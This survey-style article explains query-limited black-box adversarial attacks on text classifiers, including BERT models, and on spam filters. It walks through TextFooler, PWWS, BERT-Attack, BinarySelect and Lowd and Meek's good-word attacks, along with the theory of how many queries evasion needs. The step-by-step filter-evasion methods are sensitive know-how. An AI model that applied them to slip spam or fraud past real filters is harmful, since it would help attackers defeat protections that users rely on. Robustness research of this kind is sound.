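# Black-box adversarial attacks on text and other discrete sequences with a limited number of queries

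## What the attacker can change, see and spend

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed number of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, spam or legitimate for an email, or one of four topics for a news story. Other classifiers work on other sequences of separate items, such as a customer's bank transactions, the calls a program makes to its operating system, or the amino acids in a protein. An adversarial attack alters an input so that the classifier gets it wrong while a person would still read it the same way. Spammers and fraudsters can use such attacks to avoid detection. Researchers mostly build them to measure how easily a classifier can be made to fail, and sometimes to train a more robust one on the altered inputs.

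The victim model is the classifier under attack. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows nothing about its architecture, parameters or training data, and can only send it inputs and read its outputs. A query is one input sent to the model and the output it returns. The query budget is the maximum number of queries the attacker may make while attacking one original input.

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, were among the first to work in this setting with text. One of the models they attacked was a recurrent neural network trained on IMDB film reviews, with 90% accuracy on unseen reviews. It gave a 78.0% probability of "negative" to a short review that begins "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, "considered"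 with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The model classified the altered review as "positive", with a probability of 59.8%.

### The problem in symbols

Write the input as a sequence $s = (w_0, \dots, w_{l-1})$ of $l$ items whose true class is $y$. For each position the attacker fixes a candidate set $C(w_i)$, which holds the original item and the replacements allowed there. The search space is every sequence that takes one item from each candidate set. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, state the attacker's task as

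$$\min_{s' \in \prod_i C(w_i)} d(s, s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{y' \neq y} f(s')_{y'} - f(s')_y \ge 0.$$

$d$ is the number of positions at which the two sequences differ (the Hamming distance), and $f(s')$ is the victim's list of scores, one per class. The left side of the constraint is the margin, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. With probabilities as the scores, the IMDB review's margin rose from 0.220 − 0.780 = −0.560 to 0.598 − 0.402 = +0.196, with $d = 5$.

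*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate constraint that the attacker may use at most $\eta$ queries to find $s'$. An attacker with a few hundred queries cannot confirm that four changes would have failed where five succeeded, so the attack stops with the best sequence found so far.

An attack on an image classifier can follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the victim's error fastest. Without access to the victim's internals, the attacker can still estimate that direction by changing pixels slightly and observing the scores, and thousands of these changes together can remain unnoticeable to a viewer. In text, no word lies one per cent of the way from "terrible" to "horrific", so there is no gradient with respect to the words, and, as Alzantot and colleagues point out, a reader can see every change. A single change can also reverse the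 meaning. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that identifies gender from text. Replacing "she" with "he" changes the model's answer, but the attack is invalid because the correct answer changes too.

### Where the replacements come from

Keeping the meaning therefore depends on the candidate sets, which the attacker builds from public resources without querying the target model.

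WordNet, a hand-made database of English synonyms, is the cautious choice for finding substitutes, but it offers few. Zang and colleagues found none for "pie" in a sentence about a woman who breaks a pie dish. Across their three datasets, WordNet supplied an average of 3.1 to 3.6 substitutes per word.

Word vectors are a more flexible source of replacement words. A word vector is a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near a given word in text, so words used in similar contexts end up close together. This includes antonyms. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive", and "west" nearest to "east". Their solution, counter-fitting, adjusts existing vectors to reduce the sum of three penalties. It measures the distance between two words as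 one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The first penalty applies to known antonyms whose distance is below 1 (a right angle), the second to known synonyms whose distance is above 0, and the third to words that move away from their original neighbours, which helps preserve the other information in the vectors. After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". This list is much better, although "afford" is a verb and can't replace an adjective.

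HowNet, which Zang and colleagues brought to this problem, labels more than a hundred thousand English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, or minimal units of meaning. One word may replace another if they share a part of speech and some sense of each has the same sememes. This yields 11 to 14 substitutes per word, though "pie" had dozens, including "cheese", "popcorn", "ham", "cream" and "cake". Zang and colleagues count many of these as appropriate, and for a sentiment classifier they probably are, since swapping one food for another is unlikely to change the sentiment. But HowNet often gives a word for the same kind of thing rather than a synonym, and whether that preserves the true class depends on what the classes are.

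A masked language model, which is trained to fill gaps in sentences, can propose replacement words that suit the context. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT, Google's pre-trained language model, to attack classifiers built from BERT. It leaves the target word visible when generating alternatives, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well suggest "dog". BERT still doesn't separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the method removes antonyms with a dictionary.

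Attacks on sequences other than text build their sets of allowed substitutions in the same way, but from different sources. For proteins, Lee and colleagues allow one amino acid to replace another when laboratory measurements show that the exchange has little effect on a protein's activity.

Most attacks then filter their candidate words. TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), takes up to 50 of the original word's nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space, all with a cosine of at least 0.7, and keeps those with the same part of speech as the original (which removes "afford"). It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and encodes the old and new versions with the model from *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018), which turns an English string into a vector of fixed length. If the cosine between the two vectors is below a threshold,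 TextFooler discards the candidate.

These thresholds can substantially affect an attack's results. When Zang and colleagues loosened the settings of one earlier attack that uses word vectors, its success rate against a BERT classifier of short film reviews rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of its successes in which human readers still saw the original sentiment fell from 74.5% to 56.5%.

### Scores or only a label

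In a score-based attack, also called soft-label, the victim returns its probabilities. If the attacker changes only the first "terrible" in the IMDB review to "horrific", the probability of the negative label might fall from 78% to 74% (the 74 is invented for illustration). From that one query the attacker learns that this word matters and that "horrific" lowers the probability. Another query with "horrifying" in the same place shows which replacement lowers it more.

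In a hard-label attack, also called a decision-based attack, the victim returns only the predicted class. If there are two classes and the original text is labelled "negative", every altered text gets the same label until the probability of that class falls below one half. Until then, the attacker can't tell which changes are helping. Each reply carries at most one bit of information, and replies near the original text carry almost none because the attacker could have guessed them. Many hard-label attacks therefore start with a text altered so heavily that its label has already flipped, then work back towards the original.

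Most authors call both kinds of access black-box, but *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) notes that some prefer "greybox" when the victim returns probabilities.

Researchers also disagree about which kind of access is realistic. Lee and colleagues defend score access because commercial language services from Google and Amazon return scores. Guo and colleagues hold that most real-world services do not. They may have different victims in mind. A company that sells sentiment analysis has good reason to include a confidence score, while the sender of a blocked email learns only that it did not arrive.

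### How researchers keep score

Three measures appear in nearly every experiment, and Lee and colleagues define them carefully:

- The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds a misclassified version.
- The modification rate is the share of positions changed, averaged over the successful attacks only.
- The average number of queries covers every input attacked, failures included.

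Some papers report the victim's accuracy after the attack instead of a success rate. The success rate is the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. For example, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%, so it succeeded on (90.9 − 13.6)/90.9, or 85%, of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly.

The modification rate is averaged over successful attacks only, which can mislead. An attack that fails on every hard input leaves those inputs out of its average, so it appears to make only small changes. Lee and colleagues saw this effect when they compared their own attack with PWWS, an older greedy attack, on news stories. Over each attack's own successes, the modification rates were nearly equal, at 17.8% for their attack and 18.3% for PWWS. Over the 262 stories on which both attacks succeeded, the rates were 14.0% and 17.8%.

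Success rate cannot always distinguish hard-label attacks. Guo and colleagues tested their own attack and four older ones, all of which start with the same random procedure for finding a misclassified text, so they all succeed equally often against any given victim model. The attacks differ in how much of the original text they have restored when the query budget runs out. *OASIS* (2026), a more recent hard-label study, accordingly compares attacks at a fixed query budget by the share of tokens modified and by semantic similarity. Semantic similarity is the closeness of the original and modified texts according to a sentence encoder, and it is an imperfect measure of whether they mean the same thing.

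### Ten words, five choices each

If each word's candidate set contains the original word and four substitutes, the search space for a ten-word sentence contains $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ sequences, including the original. For a hundred-word text, it contains $5^{100}$, or roughly $8 \times 10^{69}$.

A greedy attack avoids trying every combination by visiting each position once, in an order fixed in advance. At the first position it tries the four substitutes, keeps whichever most reduces the score of the true class, and moves on. Lee and colleagues put the number of sequences such an attack can reach at $\sum_i |C(w_i)| - l + 1$. For the ten-word sentence that is 50 − 10 + 1 = 41, which counts the original plus four trials at each of ten positions. For the hundred-word text it is 401. Finding a good order typically takes one more query per word. The attack needs far fewer queries than an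 exhaustive search, but it will usually miss a pair of changes that works only in combination.

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compares several search methods over the same candidate sets, with no limit on queries. The table gives their success rates and average number of queries for BERT on Yelp business reviews, and shows how much attackers lose by using "ranked greedy", the method just described. Ranked greedy orders words by how much the score changes when the attacker deletes them. "Full greedy" reconsiders every remaining position before each change. Beam search does the same but keeps the best eight texts at each step, and the particle swarm keeps 60 altered texts and recombines them.

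| Search method | Counter-fitted vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy | 33.7%, 189 | 54.3%, 238 | 91.9%, 364 |
| Full greedy | 39.5%, 810 | 63.2%, 1,480 | 93.2%, 3,668 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7%, 5,546 | 67.3%, 9,674 | 95.6%, 19,810 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 74.9%, 28,971 | 96.6%, 62,346 |

In the first column, using about a hundred times as many queries adds 13.5 percentage points. In the top row, changing the candidate source and its filters adds 58 points with less than twice the queries. Yoo and colleagues concluded that when a new attack uses its own candidate sets, we can't tell whether its search is better until someone runs the older searches on those sets too.

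### Why queries run out

The simplest reason for limiting queries is price. AWS's *Amazon Comprehend* page counts sentiment requests in units of 100 characters, with a minimum of three units per request, and Wring's *AWS Comprehend pricing guide* (2026) lists the rate as $0.0001 per unit. A query of up to 300 characters costs $0.0003, so a thousand cost 30 cents. Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language pricing* page uses units of 1,000 characters for sentiment analysis, so a one-line review costs as much as a 1,000-character paragraph.

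At rates like these, price explains less than the literature tends to assume, and it hardly accounts for a limit of a few hundred queries on a single text. An IMDB review of 215 words has perhaps 1,200 characters, or 12 of Amazon's units, so a thousand queries about it would cost $1.20. Price does rule out the methods that use the most queries. Lee and colleagues recorded an average of 113,343 queries per IMDB review for a particle swarm, which would cost about $136 per review. The cost also adds up for anyone with thousands of texts to alter.

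Attackers have to limit their queries mainly because of rate limits and the risk of exposure. An operator can cap the requests it accepts from one account, and Ye, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *TextHoaxer*, objected that earlier hard-label attacks assumed no such cap. Guo and colleagues add that sending many similar inputs may give the attacker away, since anyone who looks can easily spot hundreds of near-copies of one review. Against a spam or fraud filter, a query that is flagged may hurt the attacker far more than one that passes. *SEP-Attack* (2026) treats the number of queries as the main practical obstacle for this family of attacks, despite their high success rates.

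Guo and colleagues based their query limits on the average number of queries TextFooler used. They allowed 50, 100 or 150 queries for film reviews of about 20 words, and 400, 700 or 1,000 for 215-word IMDB reviews. These limits include the queries used to find a starting text. Against BERT, LeapAttack, one of the older hard-label attacks in their comparison, changed 23.6% of the words in the short reviews when limited to 50 queries and 14.7% when allowed 150.

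## Spam filters and the theory of how many queries an attack needs

The earliest query attacks on text targeted spam filters. A Bayesian filter learns from labelled mail how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. The most popular kind, naive Bayes, gives each word a weight, the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Words typical of legitimate mail have negative weights, so a spammer can add enough of them to offset a word typical of spam.

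In 2002 Paul Graham, an early champion of these filters, argued that spammers could not exploit this because the most innocent words in anyone's mail are the names of friends and terms from work, which differ from one recipient to the next. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes two tests he had presented in 2004 on POPFile, a Bayesian filter he wrote. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he also put a web bug in each message, an image on the sender's server that the recipient's mail program fetched if the message got through. He used the results to train a second Bayesian filter on the added words. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message past POPFile.

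In current terms this was a hard-label attack with a surrogate, a statistical model fitted to past queries. Graham-Cumming called it impractical, and it depended entirely on the image. Atwood, in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, notes that Windows XP Service Pack 2 closed this channel in Outlook Express by blocking images from senders outside the user's address book. A spammer could also do without queries. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, a post to a Python mailing list, reports that his filter treated around 40% of the uncommon words he found near his own email address online as purely legitimate. That method worked less well than the web bug, but it weakens Graham's argument that spammers have no way to find such words.

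### Good words

Adding random words rarely gets a blocked message through, and the attacker learns very little from a long run of blocked messages. In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, solved this by starting at the filter's boundary. Their attacker turns a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time until the filter's classification changes. The versions just before and just after the change differ by one word, so one is barely legitimate and the other barely spam. The attacker then adds dictionary words to the barely-spam message, one per query. Any word that gets the message accepted must have a negative weight.

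This attack, First-N, stops when it has found a set number of good words. A longer attack, Best-N, also ranks them. It adds a spammy word and one good word at a time to the barely-spam message, which passes the filter only if the good word outweighs the spammy one.

Lowd and Meek trained two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter's weights are set to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The table shows how many words a spammer must add to get half of the blocked spam through, and how many queries it takes to find those words.

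| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No queries | 112 words | 149 words |
| First-N | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Best-N | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

The attack without queries uses words that are much more common in ordinary English than in spam. Its reported results are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever of four sources of English worked best against each filter, and the best source for one filter was the worst for the other. Before the attack, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it gave large weights to more words, which made it easier to defeat once an attacker had found those words.

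Recent work on text classifiers limits attacks to a few hundred queries, but those queries are spent on one text. The few thousand queries used to build a good-word list produce words that work in every message the spammer sends until the filter changes. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries would be reasonable for a list that gets 10 million emails through, and that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. They found frequent retraining to be an effective defence. First-N words cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63%, and retraining on attacked messages removed the loss. This defence depends on the operator retraining faster than spammers can find new words.

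### The cheapest message that gets through

First-N and Best-N come with no guarantee that the altered message is close to the shortest possible change. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out when an attacker can have one. They describe a message by $n$ features and write $x^a$ for the message the spammer would most like to send. The cost of sending $x$ instead is

$$a(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|,$$

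where $a_i > 0$ is the cost of changing feature $i$. Removing the product's name would cost a spammer more than removing most other words. If every $a_i$ is 1, the cost is uniform, and for words that are simply present or absent it equals the number of words added or removed.

The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter accepts. The attacker knows the cost function, starts with one blocked and one accepted message, and sees only labels. Lowd and Meek call a class of classifiers ACRE learnable (for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") if some algorithm always finds an accepted message with the minimal cost, and the number of queries it needs grows only polynomially with the number of features and with the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting messages. A class is ACRE $k$-learnable if, under the same limit on queries,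 some algorithm always finds an accepted message that costs at most $k$ times the minimum. A polynomial number of queries can still be very large. If the features are 23,000 words, an algorithm that needs $n^2$ queries for $n$ features would send more than 500 million.

Linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, are $(1+\epsilon)$-learnable for any $\epsilon > 0$ when their features are continuous. The attacker finds a point just inside the boundary, then moves one feature at a time, using binary search to find where the label changes. The shorter the distance to that change, the larger the feature's weight. The attacker can then evade the classifier at the lowest cost by changing only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

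With yes-or-no features, a word is either in the message or not, so the attacker can only add or remove the most useful word, not increase its effect further. Even finding out whether a word matters can be intractable. Suppose one word has weight ½, all the others have whole-number weights, and the threshold is a whole number $t$. The word with weight ½ changes the label only if the weights of the other words in the message add up to exactly $t$. Deciding whether any selection of those words does so is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

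The attacker doesn't need to know every weight, though. Lowd and Meek proved that linear classifiers with yes-or-no features are 2-learnable under uniform cost, with this algorithm:

1. Start with an accepted message and list the changes that separate it from the ideal message $x^a$.
2. Undo each change in turn, and leave it undone if the filter still accepts the message.
3. Try replacing each pair of remaining changes with a single change not yet in use, and keep the replacement if the filter accepts it.
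4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass alters nothing.

For example, suppose the ideal message scores 6 above the threshold, and the smallest evasion makes two changes that each lower the score by 3. The attacker has a message with five changes that each lower the score by 1.4, for a total of 7. Undoing any one of them reduces the total to 5.6, which is not enough to evade the filter. But any two of them lower the score by only 2.8, so the attacker can replace them with one change that lowers it by 3. After two such replacements, the remaining changes lower the score by 3, 3 and 1.4, and the attacker can undo the last one because the other two total 6.

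The general proof is similar. Let the ideal message exceed the threshold by $g$, and let the evasion with the fewest changes use $m$ of them. Its best change must be worth at least $g/m$. Suppose the attacker's message has more than $2m$ changes, and step 2 can't undo any of them. Then setting one change aside leaves at least $2m$ others that are worth less than $g$ in total. If we form $m$ pairs from these, at least one pair is worth less than $g/m$. Step 3 can replace that pair with the best change from the smallest evasion, so the algorithm can stop only when the message has $2m$ changes or fewer. If the two messages share some changes, the same argument applies to the rest.

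With 23 changes and a 23,000-word dictionary, trying every pair in step 3 could take almost six million queries per pass. Lowd and Meek used a version that tests fewer pairs and records which changes can never help, and ran it on the same kinds of filter. The median attack changed 23 words and used 261,000 queries against naive Bayes, and changed 10 words and used 119,000 queries against maximum entropy. Limiting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words cut the median queries to 25,000 and 10,000, but the attacks needed a few more changes. No attack made more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, which is well within the guarantee. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% of runs against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found the boundary.

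### Evasion without reconstruction

The method for continuous features estimates every weight, so the attacker gets a near-copy of the classifier. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that a near-copy is more than an attacker needs. The result covers classifiers whose blocked or accepted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. These include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept everything within a sphere.

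Suppose the blocked region is convex and there are $D$ continuous features. The points that cost at most $C$ to reach from the attacker's ideal point form a diamond with $2D$ corners, each reached by raising or lowering one feature. If the classifier blocks every corner, then by convexity it blocks the whole diamond, so the minimal cost is above $C$. If it accepts a corner, that corner is an evasion with cost $C$. The attacker therefore learns from at most $2D$ queries whether to try a higher or a lower cost next.

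Binary search on the cost then takes $L$ rounds, where

$$L = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{\log_2 (C^-/C^+)}{\log_2 (1+\epsilon)} \right\rceil.$$

$C^-$ is the cost of the accepted point the attacker starts with, and $C^+$ is a cost known to be too low. With 100 features, a starting ratio $C^-/C^+$ of 1,024 and a tolerance of 10%, $L$ is 7 and the attack needs at most 1,400 queries. A refined version takes several steps in one direction before checking the others, so the number of queries grows as about $D\sqrt{L}$ instead of $DL$.

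Reconstruction takes far more queries for these classifiers. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, note that learning the boundary of a general convex region takes a number of queries exponential in the number of features. Their attacker needs so few because it leaves almost all of the boundary unknown. If the accepted region is convex, checking the corners is not enough, since the region may enter the diamond between them. For that case they give a randomised algorithm that still needs only polynomially many queries.

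### How few queries could ever be enough

An algorithm that succeeds with 1,400 queries doesn't rule out a better one that needs 50. A defender would like a lower bound, which limits every possible attacker. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, derived one for an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning algorithm, but not the particular training examples or any random choices made in training. After asking $q$ yes-or-no questions, this attacker must commit to a plan $p$, a rule that assigns a small change to every input. The plan works if it causes at least half as many errors as the best possible plan would. If the attacker may fail with probability at most $\kappa$, then

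$$q \ge \log_2 \frac{1-\kappa}{\max_p \Pr[\,p \text{ works}\,]}.$$

The probability is over all the classifiers that training might have produced. An attacker who receives $q$ yes-or-no answers can see at most $2^q$ different sequences of answers, and so can end up with at most $2^q$ different plans. If each plan works against only a small share of the possible classifiers, the attacker needs many plans to cover nearly all of them. For example, if no plan works against more than one classifier in a million, an attacker who must succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 queries.

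Głuch and Urbanke describe this as a bound in terms of the entropy of decision boundaries, which is how unpredictable the boundary is to someone who doesn't know the training data. Their examples show how much the bound depends on the learning algorithm. They place two classes on parallel line segments and classify each new point by its nearest training example. The boundary then depends on where the training examples happen to fall along the segments, and the number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to the number of examples. If the learner instead fits a single straight line to the same data, the attacker can recover the line by finding two points on it with binary search, however many training examples there were.

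The bound applies to attacks on a whole population of inputs, so it gives little protection against someone who wants to get one email through. It is also much weaker than a certificate, which proves that no allowed change alters the prediction on a given input.

### What changes with words

Binary search needs a halfway point to query, but two texts that differ at one position have no text between them. An attacker can still compare the effects of words, as Best-N does, but can't measure a weight to any desired precision. The diamond argument also fails, because it relies on changing one feature as much as necessary, and a feature can't be changed any further once its word has been replaced.

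Głuch and Urbanke state their theorem for continuous inputs, but its counting argument also applies to discrete ones because the step that counts sequences of replies depends only on the number of possible answers. For the same reason, the bound is weaker against score-based attacks. A probability given to four decimal places has 10,001 possible values and can carry about 13 bits, so the minimum number of queries falls by a factor of about 13.

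Discrete inputs also affect the defender. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, showed that when an attacker may flip up to $\rho$ yes-or-no features, the training data a learner needs to stay correct grows at least as fast as $2^\rho$, even if the true rule only requires certain features to be present. But a finite input space can also help a learner who can ask for counterexamples near its training points. Such a learner needs only a limited number of requests to learn a linear classifier over yes-or-no features, while over continuous features no limit exists unless the attacker's precision is bounded.

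### Five positions, four replacements

The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on the victim model. Suppose an attacker can replace five words, each with one of four alternatives, and only one combination of five replacements flips the label. There are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ such combinations. Each failed query rules out only the combination it tried, so a hard-label attacker needs about 512 queries on average.

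The counting bound is only $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ queries because it assumes that each answer can halve the remaining possibilities. Here the first answer is almost certain to be "no change", so it provides only about 0.011 bits of information on average. Lowd and Meek give a more extreme example, a classifier that accepts only two of all possible messages. An attacker who starts with the less desirable one can find the other only by luck or by a search whose length grows exponentially with the number of features.

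Now suppose the victim returns scores, and each replacement changes the score by a fixed amount regardless of the other words. The attacker queries the original text once for a baseline, then tests each of the 20 replacements with one query to measure its effect. The attacker can then choose the best replacement at each position and calculate the combined score without another query.

The scores help only because the effects add up. If the score did not change until all five replacements were in place, a score-based attacker would need as many queries as a hard-label one. In a 100-word text where the same five replacements are the only ones that matter, a hard-label attacker who already has a misclassified version with every word replaced can identify the five in 100 queries by restoring the words one at a time. Finding that version is harder, because a random choice among four replacements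 at each position works on average once in 1,024 attempts.

Neural text classifiers fall in between. In the comparison by Yoo and colleagues, with candidates from counter-fitted vectors, ranked greedy search succeeded about 70% as often as particle swarm search on Yelp reviews, using about 1% as many queries. Ranked greedy search tests words largely in isolation, so its success suggests that word effects in these reviews often nearly add up. Some guarantees for greedy search require only submodularity, a condition weaker than strict additivity, under which each change helps less as others accumulate. A budget of a few hundred queries is therefore ample if words affect the classifier's output almost independently, but far too small if the label depends on a rare combination of words.

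## TextFooler and other attacks that rank words and replace them one at a time

If words affect a classifier almost independently, an attacker who sees its scores can find the few words that matter most and change only those. TextFooler is the best-known attack of this kind, and later attacks are usually compared with it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence film review, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", which reversed a recurrent network's classification of the review.

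The attack works as follows:

1. Query the original text to get the score of its true class.
2. Delete each word in turn, query the shortened text, and record how far the score falls.
3. Sort the words by this fall, and strike out stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "when".
4. Take the first word left on the list, build its candidate set, and query the text with each candidate in place.
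5. If any candidate flips the label, choose the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the true class's score most, if any does, and return to step 4 with the next word.

Write $F_Y(X)$ for the score the victim gives the true class $Y$ on text $X$, and $X_{\setminus i}$ for the text without word $i$. The importance of word $i$ is

$$I_i = \begin{cases} F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus i}) & \text{if the label stays } Y, \\ \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus i})\big) + \big(F_{\bar Y}(X_{\setminus i}) - F_{\bar Y}(X)\big) & \text{if it changes to } \bar Y. \end{cases}$$

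If there are only two classes, their probabilities add up to one, so the two brackets in the second line are equal. A word whose deletion flips the label therefore gets a score of twice the drop in the original label's probability.

To test whether the ranking matters, Jin and colleagues replaced it with a random order and kept the share of changed words the same. On film reviews of about 20 words, the ranked attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, and the random one only to 68.3%. On news stories, the ranked attack cut accuracy to 12.5% and the random one to 80.8%. The ranking clearly finds better words to change. But the random attack needed one fewer query per word of text, and with the share of changed words fixed, it couldn't use the saved queries to change more words. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ranking is the best use of a small number of queries.

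### What PWWS and BERT-Attack do differently

Deleting a word measures how much the victim model relies on it, but even an important word may have no synonym that lowers the true class's probability. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) address this with PWWS, introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, which tries replacements before ranking the words. For each word, PWWS queries the model with every WordNet synonym and selects the one that lowers the true class's probability most. It then ranks the words by the size of that drop, weighted by the word's saliency, which is how much the probability drops when the word is hidden.

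This gives a better order but takes many more queries. A text of $n$ words with $c$ synonyms each takes about $n(1+c)$ queries before the first change, or 800 for 200 words with three synonyms each. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, by Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, reports results for both PWWS and an attack that ranks words by deletion and also takes its synonyms from WordNet. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on IMDB reviews, PWWS averaged 1,498 queries and changed 5% of the words. The deletion attack averaged 425 queries and changed 7%, and both succeeded on nearly every review. Against DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, PWWS succeeded on only 56% of reviews and the deletion attack on 70%, so the two probably differ in more than their ranking.

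*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) calls PWWS state of the art and reports that it had a success rate of 79.9% against a recurrent network, with 15.3% of words changed.

BERT-Attack ranks words as TextFooler does, except that it replaces each word with a placeholder instead of deleting it, so the other words keep their positions. It then tries to replace only a fixed percentage of the words, those ranked most important. The bigger difference is that its candidate replacements come from BERT instead of word vectors. BERT runs once over the original text to produce candidates for every position. For rare words, which BERT splits into pieces, the attack combines likely pieces and keeps the combinations with the lowest perplexity under BERT.

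The table gives the original results against BERT classifiers, which were strong models at the time. Each cell shows the classifier's accuracy after the attack, the share of words changed and the average number of queries. Accuracy before the attacks was between 90.9% and 97.8%.

| Texts | Average length | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News stories | 43 words | 12.5%, 22.0%, 357 | 10.6%, 15.4%, 213 |
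| Yelp reviews | 157 words | 6.6%, 12.8%, 743 | 5.1%, 4.1%, 273 |
| IMDB reviews | 215 words | 13.6%, 6.1%, 1,134 | 11.4%, 4.4%, 454 |
| Real and fake news | 885 words | 19.3%, 11.7%, 4,403 | 15.5%, 1.1%, 1,558 |

Older networks did even worse against TextFooler, which reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB from 89.2% to 0.0% with 3.5% of words changed and 524 queries. BERT-Attack's lead over TextFooler is weak evidence that BERT-Attack's search is better, because the two attacks use different candidate replacements and filters.

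### Two hundred queries before the first change

Ranking takes one query per word, which adds up to about a fifth of TextFooler's queries on IMDB and nearly half of BERT-Attack's. On the long news articles, it makes up more than half of BERT-Attack's queries. The better an attack's candidate replacements are, the larger the share of its queries that it uses for ranking.

Ranking the words of a 200-word review by deleting each in turn takes 201 queries, including one for the original text. An attacker with a budget of 100 runs out about halfway through the deletions, before replacing any words. TextFooler even uses queries to score stop words, which it then removes from the list, although it could recognise them without any queries. If 80 of the 200 words were stop words, skipping them would still leave 120 to score, which is over the budget. The attack also needs queries to test replacements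 after the ranking, and each word may have dozens of candidates.

Short texts hardly have this problem. Ranking a 20-word film review takes 20 queries.

### Halving the text

*BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) replaces the word-by-word deletions with something like a binary search. It queries the model with the first half of the text deleted, then with the second half deleted. It keeps the half whose deletion lowered the score more, and splits that half in the same way until one word is left. For a 200-word text, this takes eight splits and 16 queries. In general, selecting the first word to replace in a text of $n$ words takes about $2\log_2 n$ queries.

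To find a second word, the attack returns to its stored scores and continues from the unexplored piece whose deletion lowered the score most. Ghosh and Rusert counted the queries this search used on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Finding the first word took 17.2 queries on average and finding the first ten took 57.0, while deleting every word in turn took 230.6. On news stories, finding the first ten words took 35.9 queries and the full ranking took 39.5, so the search saved few queries. If the attack explores the whole text of $n$ words, it needs nearly $2n$ queries, about twice as many as the plain ranking.

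Halving also finds different words. In an invented example, the first half of a negative review contains "terrible" and "superb", and the second half contains "slow". Deleting "terrible" alone would lower the negative score by 0.30. Deleting the whole first half also removes "superb", and the two effects nearly cancel, so the score falls by only 0.03. Deleting the second half lowers it by 0.08, so the search continues there and finds "slow". Both methods can miss "terrible" and "awful" if the two words are in different halves and either is enough to keep the score high, because deleting one of them, alone or with its whole half, barely changes the score.

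Such misses seem common in long texts. In 583 of the 1,000 IMDB reviews, the first ten words BinarySelect found did not include the one whose deletion alone mattered most. Ten words picked at random did not include it in 921 reviews. BinarySelect missed it in 255 of the news stories.

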